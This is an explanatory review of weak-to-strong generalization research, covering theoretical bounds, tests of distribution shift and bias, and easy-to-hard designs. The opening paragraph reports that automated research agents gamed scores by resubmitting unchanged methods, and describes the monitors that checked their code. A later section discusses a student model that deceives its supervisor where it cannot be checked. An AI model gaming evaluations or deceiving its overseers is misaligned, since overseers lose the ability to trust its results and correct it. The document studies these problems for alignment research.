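Part of the team tightened the controls on its agents in its next project. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The project's research paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor had to approve their code before it ran, and a separate evaluator kept the held-out data away from them. Anthropic (2026) still reports excluding 2.4% of cases for cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping noise would raise its score.

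That project borrowed the idea of automated researchers but not the weak-to-strong problem, so it doesn't show whether the 0.97 would hold up. Other groups could test that by reusing the released code. About three months after the code's release, SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research* page showed 279 stars, which GitHub users give to projects to bookmark them. Papers on automated research, such as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), cite the study. But no independent group appears to have published a rerun by early October 2026, so the comparison between old and new methods still depends on one team's work with one pair of small models.

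## Mathematical explanations of why a student can beat its teacher

Comparing methods doesn't explain why a student trained only to imitate its supervisor ends up more accurate than the supervisor. The earliest evidence comes from Burns and colleagues, who made artificial labels to find out which mistakes a student copies.

### Equally accurate labels can teach different things

The OpenAI team recorded the internal representation of each SciQ question in a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family. Each representation is a long list of numbers. The supervisors and students were both linear probes. Each supervisor had access to only the first part of the list, while the students had access to that part and more, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers.

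The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000 for the students. The students barely improved on the supervisors, and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right, so the students had copied the supervisors' mistakes.

The team then replaced these labels with gold labels, flipped at random until they were exactly as inaccurate. Students trained on the flipped labels scored well above the labels' accuracy. Random errors follow no pattern in the questions, so a model that learns the general trend averages them away. Suppose 101 questions are nearly identical and each label has an independent 60% chance of being right. The majority label will be right about 98% of the time.

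In a third version, the team added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that read 300 numbers. Students ended up about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels, having removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

The team saw the same dependence on its language datasets. It flipped gold labels to match a real weak supervisor's error rate, but varied which examples it flipped: random ones, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or the examples on which the ceiling model was least confident or most confidently correct. PGR varied widely between these sets. Students often improved throughout training when the errors were random, but when the errors were on the longest prompts, they started copying much sooner than they did with a real supervisor.

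The auxiliary confidence loss gave little protection against errors that were trivial to copy. When the team wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, naive fine-tuning recovered none of the performance gap, and the confidence loss reached an average PGR of 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

A supervisor's errors do the most harm when the student can predict them from the question. Random errors are easier for the student to overcome, but Burns and colleagues warned that they are a poor stand-in for human errors. Errors in real models aren't random either. *CritICL* (2026) found that the kinds of failure common in a family's small models were also common in its large ones, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama.

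### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved how much a student must gain under certain conditions. They considered tasks where the answer is a number, such as how soluble a molecule is, and measured error as the average squared difference from the truth. Their student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and trains only its last layer on the teacher's answers. They proved that

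student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's and the teacher's answers. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

The result depends on three assumptions:

- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that any blend of two of them is also in the set. This is true of a linear last layer.
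- The true function is in that set.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher.

The proof treats functions as points in a space, where the squared distance between two functions is their average squared difference. Training moves the student to the point in its set nearest the teacher, and the true function is elsewhere in the same set. Because the set is convex, a small step from the student straight towards the true function stays inside it.

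Suppose that, seen from the student, the directions to the teacher and to the truth were less than 90 degrees apart. A small step towards the truth would then also bring the student closer to the teacher, which is impossible, because the student is already at the nearest point. The angle must therefore be at least 90 degrees. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the longest side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two:

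(teacher to truth)² ≥ (teacher to student)² + (student to truth)²

Subtracting the disagreement from both sides gives the bound.

The guaranteed gain therefore comes entirely from what the student cannot imitate. If the student's set of functions contains the teacher's function, the nearest point in the set is the teacher itself, so the disagreement is zero and the bound guarantees no gain. OpenAI's probes were nearly in this position when they had access to everything their supervisors did.

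#### Disagreement can also mean the student is worse

The bound looks useful for oversight because measuring how often two models disagree doesn't require gold labels. But the bound also assumes that the true function is in the student's set. That assumption needs checking, and the obvious way to check it is with gold labels.

In simulations by Charikar and colleagues with an 8-layer student and a 2-layer teacher, the student's gain in accuracy over the teacher almost exactly equaled the disagreement between them. When they swapped the two networks, the disagreement almost exactly equaled the accuracy the student lost. The roles also reversed without a swap when both networks had little pretraining data, because the smaller network then learned the better representation. A large disagreement therefore shows only that the two models differ, and telling whether the student gained requires knowing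 which has the better representation.

A relaxed version of the theorem covers a student that can only get close to the truth. It adds an error term that grows with the square root of ε, the smallest error any function in the student's set can achieve. If ε is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, which is more than the 0.08 gained in the example, before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

The experiments used MolBERT, a language model pretrained on text descriptions of molecules, as the student and much smaller versions as teachers. The student's gain over its teacher tracked the disagreement between them on all three datasets. On the dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, eight students were ranked by their teacher's error minus the disagreement, and the student with the lowest value also had the lowest true error. However, its teacher was the largest of the eight, so picking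 the largest teacher would have worked too. Each student's true error was also 0.04 to 0.17 above its own value, so the simple bound didn't hold there without its error terms.

#### Extending the bound to classification

Most weak-to-strong experiments use classification, where models output probabilities. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, proved a similar inequality for cross-entropy. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, for the disagreement. The KL divergence depends on the order in which the two sets are compared, and the theorem requires the reverse of the order used in ordinary training.

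The direction matters most when the teacher is uncertain. Suppose the teacher gives yes a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.99. Ordinary training penalises the student by about 1.18, and the reversed version by about 0.46. The reversed loss therefore penalises a student less for being confident when its teacher is uncertain. OpenAI's confidence loss has a related effect through a different mechanism.

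An ordinary set of classifiers isn't convex, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju had the student blend the outputs of up to about 100 last layers, which makes the remaining error in their theorem small. On language and vision datasets, the student's gain over its teacher rose with the disagreement between them but was smaller than it, because the set of classifiers available to the student didn't contain the correct one. The theorem doesn't cover the standard experiment, in which researchers fine-tune the whole network with the ordinary loss.

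*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* removes the need for a convex set. It instead requires the student to approximate what the paper calls the teacher's posterior mean, roughly an average over the teachers that could have produced that student. Averaging removes the quirks of any single teacher. For classification, the analysis suggests that a student should gain from making more decisive predictions, and adding the reversed cross-entropy consistently improved students in the paper's experiments. This is one of the few cases in this area where theory led to a change in training that researchers then tested.

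#### What remains without a guarantee

In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved that the student's error differs from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. The proof does not assume that the student can represent the true function. The student may do better or worse than the teacher, but training reduces their disagreement and therefore the most the student can improve on the teacher.

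They proved a similar limit for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right:

difference in calibration error ≤ 2 × √(1 − e^(−disagreement))

A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor will therefore be badly calibrated, so its stated confidence will be unreliable. But the limit is loose. When the student and supervisor have a disagreement of 0.08, it allows their calibration errors to differ by 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 2.

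Yao and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on preferences about harmless responses. Students with larger supervisors were more accurate, but calibration error first fell and then rose as the supervisor grew. They took this as a sign of a trade-off between a well-calibrated supervisor and a student that differs from it. The theory permits that pattern, but also many others.

### Neighbours that contradict a wrong label

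The misfit bound takes the student's limits as given. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) asked instead what in the data might make a teacher's errors hard for its student to fit. They distinguished pseudolabel correction, where the student correctly answers examples that the teacher labelled wrongly, from coverage expansion, where it does well on examples that the teacher didn't label.

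Both effects depend on neighbours, which are examples that a model should treat alike, such as a sentence and its paraphrases. Suppose a teacher mislabels one film review but labels most of its paraphrases correctly. A student that gives similar texts the same answer can copy the mistake only by getting the paraphrases wrong too, so its training error is lower if it disagrees with the teacher on the one bad label.

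The theory therefore needs two assumptions. One is robustness, meaning that the student usually answers an example and its neighbours in the same way. The other is expansion, a measure of how well the correctly and wrongly labelled examples connect. With an expansion of c, any large enough group containing half of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among more than c/2 of the wrongly labelled ones. Leaving out a penalty for inconsistent answers, and provided the student fits the labels well enough, the bound for each class is

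student's error ≤ disagreement with labels + teacher's error × (1 − 1.5c)

Without expansion, c is 0 and the student's error could be as large as the sum of the other two quantities. When c is above two-thirds, the last term becomes negative and the student can be guaranteed to beat its teacher.

Coverage expansion requires the unlabelled examples to have enough correctly labelled neighbours, and the bound is tighter if their links to correctly and incorrectly labelled examples are in the right proportions. An easy-to-hard experiment has the same structure, with the hard problems as the unlabelled examples.

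#### A test on film reviews

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan used a deliberately crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into numbers. The table shows the student's worst error in five runs.

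| Reviews | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive, labelled | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Negative, unlabelled | No labels | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Positive, unlabelled | No labels | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The student corrected more than half of the teacher's errors on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. The bounds, calculated with a tighter version of the formula, correctly distinguished the two cases. The measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. Coverage expansion also worked compared with guessing, which would give an error of 0.5 on the unlabelled reviews.

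The choice of student matters as much as the labels. A classifier that just counts words could fit the same labels perfectly by using only "incredible" and "horrible", and it would learn nothing beyond the rule.

This evidence comes from a single dataset, with a two-word rule as the teacher. Measuring expansion also requires gold labels to identify which of the teacher's labels are wrong. Even then, the researchers could only estimate expansion, using a paraphrasing model and GPT-4 to generate neighbours. Researchers could use the method to explain an experiment that has already run, but an overseer couldn't use it to predict whether a student will correct their mistakes.

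Neighbouring examples also help explain OpenAI's results with artificial labels. A randomly flipped label has mostly correct neighbours, which contradict it. But if every long prompt has a wrong label, a long prompt's closest neighbours probably have wrong labels too, so nothing in the data contradicts the error.

### Too little time or data to copy everything

Students in OpenAI's experiments often did best partway through training and then began to copy their teachers. Several papers prove that this can happen in simple models. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies networks with a fixed random first layer and a trained last layer. The teacher has learned as well as its size allows, so all its errors come from being small. If training stops early, the student has learned the parts of the teacher's answers that are no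 more complicated than the true function. It has barely learned the more complicated parts, which contain only errors.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) derives a similar result for linear regression. The student and teacher are equally good in the directions that matter most, and the student can beat the teacher by learning less in the remaining ones. In those directions, the teacher has a noise term of 1/2 and the student has one of 2δ², where δ measures how much the student learns there. With δ = 0.1, the student's noise term is 0.02. If its other errors are small, the student does better whenever δ is below 0.5.

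*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simple convolutional network, the kind used for images, teaching a nonlinear one. With plenty of data, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but further training could undo the gain. With little data, the student could fit its training labels perfectly and then do well or badly on new examples, depending on how much data it had.

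A student can beat its teacher without early stopping. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) gave a linear teacher and student the same capacity and training rule, and trained both to completion. The student could still beat the teacher if it saw a suitable number of the teacher's labels. With too few labels it learned too little of the task, and with too many it also learned the errors the teacher had picked up from its own noisy training data.

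The suitable range of label counts depends on the noise and on how the data varies. In some cases it includes every count below the number of parameters, and in others it splits in two. When the student has more features than the teacher, how much of the teacher's error the student picks up depends on whichever is scarcer, labels or features.

A trained teacher makes the same mistake each time it sees the same question, so a student with enough labels can learn the mistake as well as the task. OpenAI's random errors are different, because more data should always help to average them away.

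For evidence from larger models, Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study of distillation in language models by Busbridge and colleagues. It found that adding teacher-labelled examples eventually made students overfit to their teachers, even when the student was much more capable. This matches the upper end of the predicted range, but the study reports no threshold to compare with the theory's numbers.

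### What pretraining contributes

None of these last results depends on a pretrained student, but the usual explanation for OpenAI's findings is that the strong model already has the ability and the weak labels elicit it. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao and colleagues tried to make that explanation precise.

In this analysis, the strong model has to find one hidden direction among very many, starting either from a random direction or from one that pretraining has already turned towards the right one. In a space with a million dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the right one, and their correlation is typically about 0.001. From such a start, the strong model fails even with gold labels and does worse than the weak supervisor. From a good enough start, weak labels pull it closer to the right direction until the supervisor's bias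 stops further progress.

The researchers could prove this only for starting points within roughly 0.6 to 6 degrees of the right direction, depending on the type of network, but in simulations it worked from up to about 50 degrees away. The result depends on pretraining partly because they chose a kind of task that is especially hard to learn from a random start. They accept that in other theories the student can gain without pretraining, but argue that pretraining is the most important mechanism in language models.

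Their evidence for that is more direct than most. They ran weak-to-strong training on hundreds of checkpoints, saved at different stages of pretraining, of the open models Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors but later ones succeeded, and the change was so abrupt that the researchers called it a phase transition. Success also correlated with how linearly a model represented concepts, meaning as directions in its internal activity that a linear probe can read. These correlations don't establish what caused the success, because a model learns many things at once during pretraining.

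#### Drawing out a feature

Burns and colleagues suggested that training on weak labels makes a concept more salient in the strong model. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves a version of this for small neural networks trained as reward models. In its setup, the true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on a single direction in the input. Pretraining narrows the student's search to a small subspace that contains the direction for each task, but does not identify the direction itself. The weak teacher specialises in one task.

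One analysis showed that training on the teacher's outputs turns many of the student's neurons towards the right direction. The number of examples needed grows as s^1.5, where s is the dimension of the subspace, and doesn't depend on the dimension of the full input. With a 10,000-dimensional input and a 100-dimensional subspace, this is on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner without pretrained knowledge of the subspace would need at least about 10,000.

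The student also kept what it knew about the other tasks. In the analysis of ordinary training on the correct reward for one task, the student forgot other tasks whose directions were similar. However, the weakly supervised student trained on inputs concentrated in the relevant subspace, while the other trained on inputs from the whole space, so the difference in forgetting can't be attributed to the weak labels alone.

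The theorem explains how a weak teacher can easily point a strong model to something the model has already partly learned. It doesn't show that the student ends up more accurate than its teacher on the target task. The teacher's errors limit how closely the student can match the right direction. The experiments used only synthetic data.

### How the explanations compare

| Work | Prediction | What researchers tested it on |
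|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | The gain is at least the disagreement | Simulations, molecules, text tasks with numerical answers |
| Mulgund and Pabbaraju | The same for classification, with a reversed loss | Language and vision data |
| Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan | Errors with correctly labelled neighbours get corrected | One set of film reviews |
| Yao and colleagues, 2025 | Calibration depends on the supervisor and on disagreement | GPT-2 and Pythia |
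| Zeinalpour and Najafi | Too many weak labels remove the gain | Linear and random-feature models |
| Yao and colleagues, 2026 | The gain appears only after enough pretraining | Pythia and OLMo checkpoints |
| Awano and Suzuki | Weak labels draw out a half-known feature | Synthetic data |

In nearly all of these explanations, the student improves on its teacher because something lets it learn the teacher's useful signal while avoiding some of its errors. That could be a limit on what the student can represent, neighbouring examples with contradictory labels, a short training run or a shortage of labels. Most of the explanations are compatible and more than one could apply in the same experiment, so a result that fits one doesn't rule out the others.

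The explanations differ on what a more capable student will do. Under the misfit bound, a student flexible enough to represent its teacher exactly has no guaranteed gain. In the posterior-mean analysis, making the student larger can ensure the gain. OpenAI's larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, which supports the second view for the range of sizes tested. But those students were fine-tuned on limited data, and a much more capable model might easily predict its supervisor's errors.

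The theories also leave open why OpenAI's students recovered so much less of the gap on reward modelling than on the language datasets. Under the misfit account, the answer would depend on how easily a large model can reproduce a small model's errors about preferences. Under the neighbour account, it would depend on whether wrongly judged pairs of responses resemble correctly judged ones. Researchers could measure both with public preference data.

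## Tests of the places where the analogy may fail

Weak-to-strong experiments and theories describe one model teaching another, so how well their results apply to people supervising a more capable model depends on how similar the two situations are. Burns and colleagues named two main disanalogies, and expected both to make their results look too good. The first, imitation saliency, is that future models may copy human errors more easily than today's student models copy the errors of small models. The second, pretraining leakage, is that today's student models have already read text in which people solve the tasks. Burns and colleagues also warned that weak models may make different kinds of mistakes from people.

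Other researchers have tested conditions that the original design left out. OpenAI drew the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test questions from the same source, so no supervisor labelled unfamiliar material. The design also assumes a student that isn't trying to hide anything.

### Mistakes that are easy to copy

A model pretrained on human writing becomes good at predicting what people would write, including their mistakes. If developers then train it on human labels, it can fit them perfectly by predicting what a person would answer, and the training does not push it to use knowledge that the person lacks. Some alignment researchers call such a model a human simulator.

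Pretraining didn't teach the students in the 2023 experiments to predict the answers of a small GPT-4-family model, so they had no comparable head start in imitating their supervisors. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. That trend could reverse when the supervisor is a person, because larger models are also better at predicting people.

Students gained almost nothing when Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into each question. A human supervisor's answer would not appear in the question, but a capable model might work it out. The experiment doesn't show how fast the gains would shrink as the answer became easier to work out.

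A closer imitation of the future case would pretrain the strong model on a large body of text written by its weak supervisor before running the usual experiment. Burns and colleagues did not try this. But in a study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, a model with only 7 billion parameters learned to mislead hurried human readers under RLHF, so finding human weaknesses may not take a very capable model.

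### Answers that the student has already read

Burns and colleagues thought it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data included simple science questions like those in SciQ. A superhuman model may acquire its best abilities through reinforcement learning, with no examples of them in its pretraining data, and they expected such abilities to be harder to elicit. They suspected that examples in the pretraining data also explain why prompting GPT-4 worked so well. If so, the prompting results are a poor guide to future models.

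Their AlexNet experiment avoided the problem by using students that had never been trained on category labels. The pretraining checkpoints that Yao and colleagues tested don't settle the matter for language models, because a later checkpoint has both been trained on more answers and learned better general representations. Either could explain why only later checkpoints beat their supervisors. A cleaner test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one of them without any text resembling the test questions, and compare their PGRs.

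The theory in the same paper gives another reason to take leakage seriously. It holds that weak labels work only if the pretraining data contain a detectable pattern close enough to the one the task requires. If so, the experiments succeed partly because researchers choose tasks that pretraining has prepared the student for. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) deliberately chose image datasets relatively close to what their models had seen in pretraining. That is sensible for their study of bias, but it does not address the leakage problem.

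### Whether two models fail on the same questions

If the supervisor and the student already make the same mistakes, the student has little to correct the labels with. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right, so their measure, CAPA, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

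CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were independent. Two models that each get 80% of yes/no questions right would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, CAPA is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. On multiple-choice questions, two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

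Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, using 15 of OpenAI's language datasets and the confidence loss. Before the student trained on any weak labels, they used CAPA to measure how much its mistakes overlapped with the supervisor's. Students gained more on tasks where the overlap was smaller, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. Overlap in mistakes therefore accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation in gains between tasks, much less than the first correlation suggests.

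#### What the supervisor contributes

On average, the student was 75.1% accurate before training and 82.5% after. The supervisor was 79.2% accurate and the gold-trained ceiling model 86.3%, which gives a PGR of about 46%. Goel and colleagues argue that this ceiling is too low, because the supervisor correctly answers some questions that the ceiling model gets wrong. If we count every question that at least one of the two gets right, the ceiling rises to 89.2% and PGR falls to 33%.

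They also found that the student correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of this may be luck, because a second ceiling model trained with a different random seed would also get some of these questions right. If even part of the effect is real, weak labels do more than elicit what the student already knows. That would help human oversight, since people will probably still know some things that a more capable model doesn't.

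#### Mistakes converge as models improve

Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. Errors in the answer keys may explain some of this similarity, since good models would tend to give the same correct answer to a question whose official answer is wrong. The models also predate the current generation, so we don't know whether the trend has continued.

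Similar mistakes also bias models that act as judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. A committee of AI supervisors could therefore unanimously approve an error that all its members also make.

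All of these comparisons are between models, but OpenAI's worry was about the difference between models and people. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues, who found that image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. If language models follow the same trend, weak models will become better stand-ins for human supervisors. But going by the correlation above, a student whose mistakes resemble its human supervisor's would also gain less from that supervisor's labels.

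### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

People who oversee a more capable model will often have to judge work unlike anything they trained on. A radiologist used to one scanner, for instance, may misread images from another. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) imitated this situation by training the supervisor on data from one source and having it label data from another.

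The first test used ImageNet photographs and copies altered with 19 kinds of corruption. The supervisor learned from normal photographs, then labelled corrupted ones for the student. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds.

The team then used three datasets in which the data changes naturally, with AlexNet as the supervisor and a linear classifier on a DINO network as the student. The table gives accuracy in per cent. RAVEN, the team's own method, uses three supervisors here.

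| Dataset | What changed | Supervisor | Naive student | RAVEN student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | Camera location | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Camelyon17, tissue images | Hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Time | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet | Nothing | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

The naive student gained about 12 points over its supervisor without a distribution shift, but with one, its results ranged from a 3-point gain to a half-point loss. Performance gap recovered (PGR) averaged 1.8% across the three shifted datasets. PGR was bound to be low because the ceiling model learned from correct labels for the new data, which put it 31 to 51 points above the supervisor. But the raw gains were also small, so the formula doesn't fully explain the failure.

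Language models held up better. On Amazon reviews written by unfamiliar reviewers, PGR fell from 31% to 11% for a pair of Llama models and from 53% to 30% for a pair of Qwen models, although the shifted version gave the students more training data. The team also had a supervisor trained on Indian medical exam questions label American ones, but we can learn little from the results because the supervisor scored 25.7%, about chance with four possible answers, and the smaller student's ceiling was only 27.6%.

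The shift seemed to matter even less for preferences. Students recovered 22% of the gap when the supervisor was trained on helpfulness data and labelled harmlessness data, compared with 23% when it was trained on harmlessness data. But the published supervisor score is 59.8 both times, which is surprising if the shift made the supervisor's labels any worse.

#### Learning which supervisor to trust

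RAVEN uses several supervisors, trained from different random seeds, and lets the student learn how much weight to give each one. Supervisors with similar accuracy on familiar data can differ a lot on unfamiliar data, where the choice of supervisor therefore matters more. The student first trains on examples where all the supervisors agree, with equal weight on each supervisor. Training then alternates between updating the student and updating the supervisors' weights.

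The first stage is meant to stop the student from reducing its training error by favouring whichever supervisor already agrees with it. In most runs, the student ended up giving the most weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the new data, without seeing any gold labels. The average PGR on the three shifted datasets rose to 16%, and to 19% with five or seven supervisors.

Jeon and colleagues describe the result with three supervisors as a 55% improvement over a plain average of the same supervisors, which is a gain of 1.8 points in accuracy. They acknowledge that supervisors differing only by random seed may not capture how much human annotators vary. When they varied the supervisors' architecture or training data instead, RAVEN's average PGR was about 10%, still the best of the methods they compared. But the method can't remove a mistake that every supervisor makes, and among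 people with similar training, shared mistakes are the most likely kind.

### Bias in the supervisor's data and the student's

A supervisor may also learn the wrong lesson from data that looks familiar. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land, so a model can classify most images correctly using only the background. A link like this between label and background is called a spurious correlation. The exceptions, such as a waterbird on land, form a minority group.

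Liu and colleagues asked how the gain from weak-to-strong training depends on the size of that minority. They analysed linear regression on pretrained features. In the simplest case, the teacher and student represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student sees a very large number of weak labels. The student's gain over its teacher is then proportional to

k + M × [(t − a)² − (u − a)²]

The minority group's share is a in the teacher's training data, u in the student's data and t in the test data. M measures how clearly the teacher's representation separates the two groups, and k is the number of dimensions in which that representation mixes group information with task information.

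The last term shrinks the gain whenever the minority's share of the student's data differs from its share of the teacher's. Suppose the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's data, 10% of the student's and half of the test. The bracket is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, so the student does worse than its teacher whenever M is above 12.5 × k, and more weak labels won't help. If the minority makes up 10% of both training sets, the bracket is +0.16 and the student is sure to do better than its teacher.

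The formula also implies that balancing only the student's data can backfire. With a teacher trained on 10% minority examples, raising the student's share from 10% to 50% cuts the bracketed term from 0.16 to 0. This is probably because the teacher learned little about the minority, so adding minority examples gives the student more unreliable labels.

Experiments on four image datasets agreed with the theory. If the teacher had trained on biased data, students gained most when their own data was equally biased, and gained less as their data became more balanced. If the teacher had trained on balanced data, a larger minority share in the student's data helped. The students were classifiers on top of frozen networks, so the results may not carry over to fine-tuning a whole model.

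To repair the damage, Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss that penalises it less for disagreeing strongly with a label. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and bias. The mean improvement on each dataset was 4% to 12% relative to the ordinary student's accuracy. Accuracy on the worst-performing group in Waterbirds rose by 21%.

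OpenAI had tried the same loss on its own tasks and found no benefit. The choice of training examples may explain the different result, since it mattered more than the loss when the teacher was biased and the student's data was balanced. In that case the student was mostly unsure about minority examples, so training on the examples it was confident about brought its mix of majority and minority examples closer to the teacher's.

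### A student that does not cooperate

All of these tests change the supervisor or the data and assume that the student will show what it has learned. Burns and colleagues state this assumption in their alignment plan. They expect pretrained base models to be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, and therefore no reason to deceive their trainers. They add that this may not be true and that researchers should check it.

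*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) warns that strong models may deceive weak ones. It attributes weak-to-strong generalization to the strong model's wider knowledge, which lets it apply a goal to cases its supervisor knows nothing about. In those same cases, the supervisor can't see whether the model is pursuing that goal. The model could follow its supervisor's wishes where the supervisor can check and depart from them elsewhere.

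A deceptive student could also distort the standard measurements. If it deliberately gave the answers its supervisor expected, its PGR would be zero, the same as that of a student that had simply learned to imitate its supervisor. The confidence loss might make things worse, because it trains a student to be more confident in its own answers, which here would be the ones it had chosen to give. The mechanisms in the theoretical work also offer little protection, because they correct mistakes, not deliberate deception.

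Researchers can detect such behaviour in an experiment because they have the gold labels. An overseer without them would have to look for other signs, such as answers that contradict one another.

### Refining the setup one step at a time

Burns and colleagues said their design removed one of the main disanalogies in earlier work, but that making it more realistic was still a priority. They advised listing every assumption, testing how much the results depend on each one, and updating the design as it becomes clearer how developers will build superhuman models. They suggested, for example, having people at a third-grade level supervise today's strongest models to see whether the results look similar. This would address the difference between human and model errors more directly than any comparison between models.

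They also wanted the methods to be useful today, for instance for aligning GPT-4 with supervision from a GPT-3-level model. If the methods never helped with current models, the research would probably be on the wrong track. By that standard, the half-point gain on Claude Sonnet 4 was discouraging.

In one respect, the 2023 experiments were harder than the situation they model. The alignment plan assumes that the first model able to automate alignment research will have at most about ten thousand times as much effective compute as its supervisor, while the widest gap in the experiments was about ten million times.

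Of the disanalogies, researchers have made the most progress on errors that come from unfamiliar or biased data, where they have measured the damage and partly repaired it. For pretraining leakage, they have a few vision results and evidence that pretraining matters, but no comparison that isolates the effect of the model having seen the answers during pretraining. The evidence on imitation saliency comes mainly from OpenAI's artificial cases. Goel and colleagues measured how much models' errors overlap but didn't test the effect of changing the overlap. They say that showing cause and effect would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

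Each repair also addresses only one problem. Jeon and colleagues dealt with unfamiliar data and Liu and colleagues with biased data, and both studies used models as supervisors instead of people. A future overseer would face all these problems at once, and they could make one another worse. For example, supervisors who share a blind spot on unfamiliar data would agree on the wrong answer, and RAVEN would treat that agreement as a sign of an easy question.

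## Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

The easy-to-hard design imitates a supervisor who labels only the questions they can answer reliably. Such a supervisor gives the student no mistakes to copy.

If x is a question, y(x) its correct answer and y_w(x) the weak supervisor's answer, the two designs are:

- **Weak-to-strong:** train on y_w(x) for all kinds of x, test against y(x) for all kinds of x
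- **Easy-to-hard:** train on y(x) for easy x, test against y(x) for hard x

In the second design, the questions change between training and testing but the labels stay correct. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Burns and colleagues tested the design in an appendix to their 2023 paper and contrasted it with their main experiments, which used noisy labels. They said it was unclear which setup would be more relevant to future models.

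Training on correct labels for easy questions doesn't rule out a human simulator, a model that predicts what a person would answer instead of reporting what is true. On easy questions, a careful person would give the correct answer, so both kinds of model fit the labels equally well. Their answers differ only on hard questions, where the model has had no training.

### Chess puzzles beyond the training range

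For chess, OpenAI's team had a ready-made measure of difficulty. The website Lichess treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the person and the puzzle, and gives both an Elo rating. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 1200 would solve a puzzle rated 2000 about 1% of the time.

The team fine-tuned models on correct solutions to puzzles rated below a cutoff, which it varied from 800 to 1300. Each model trained on 50,000 puzzles, except at the lowest cutoff, where only about 25,000 were available. Across all the test puzzles, the fine-tuned models beat the same models without fine-tuning, even when the cutoff was 800. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did about as well as the models without fine-tuning or slightly worse.

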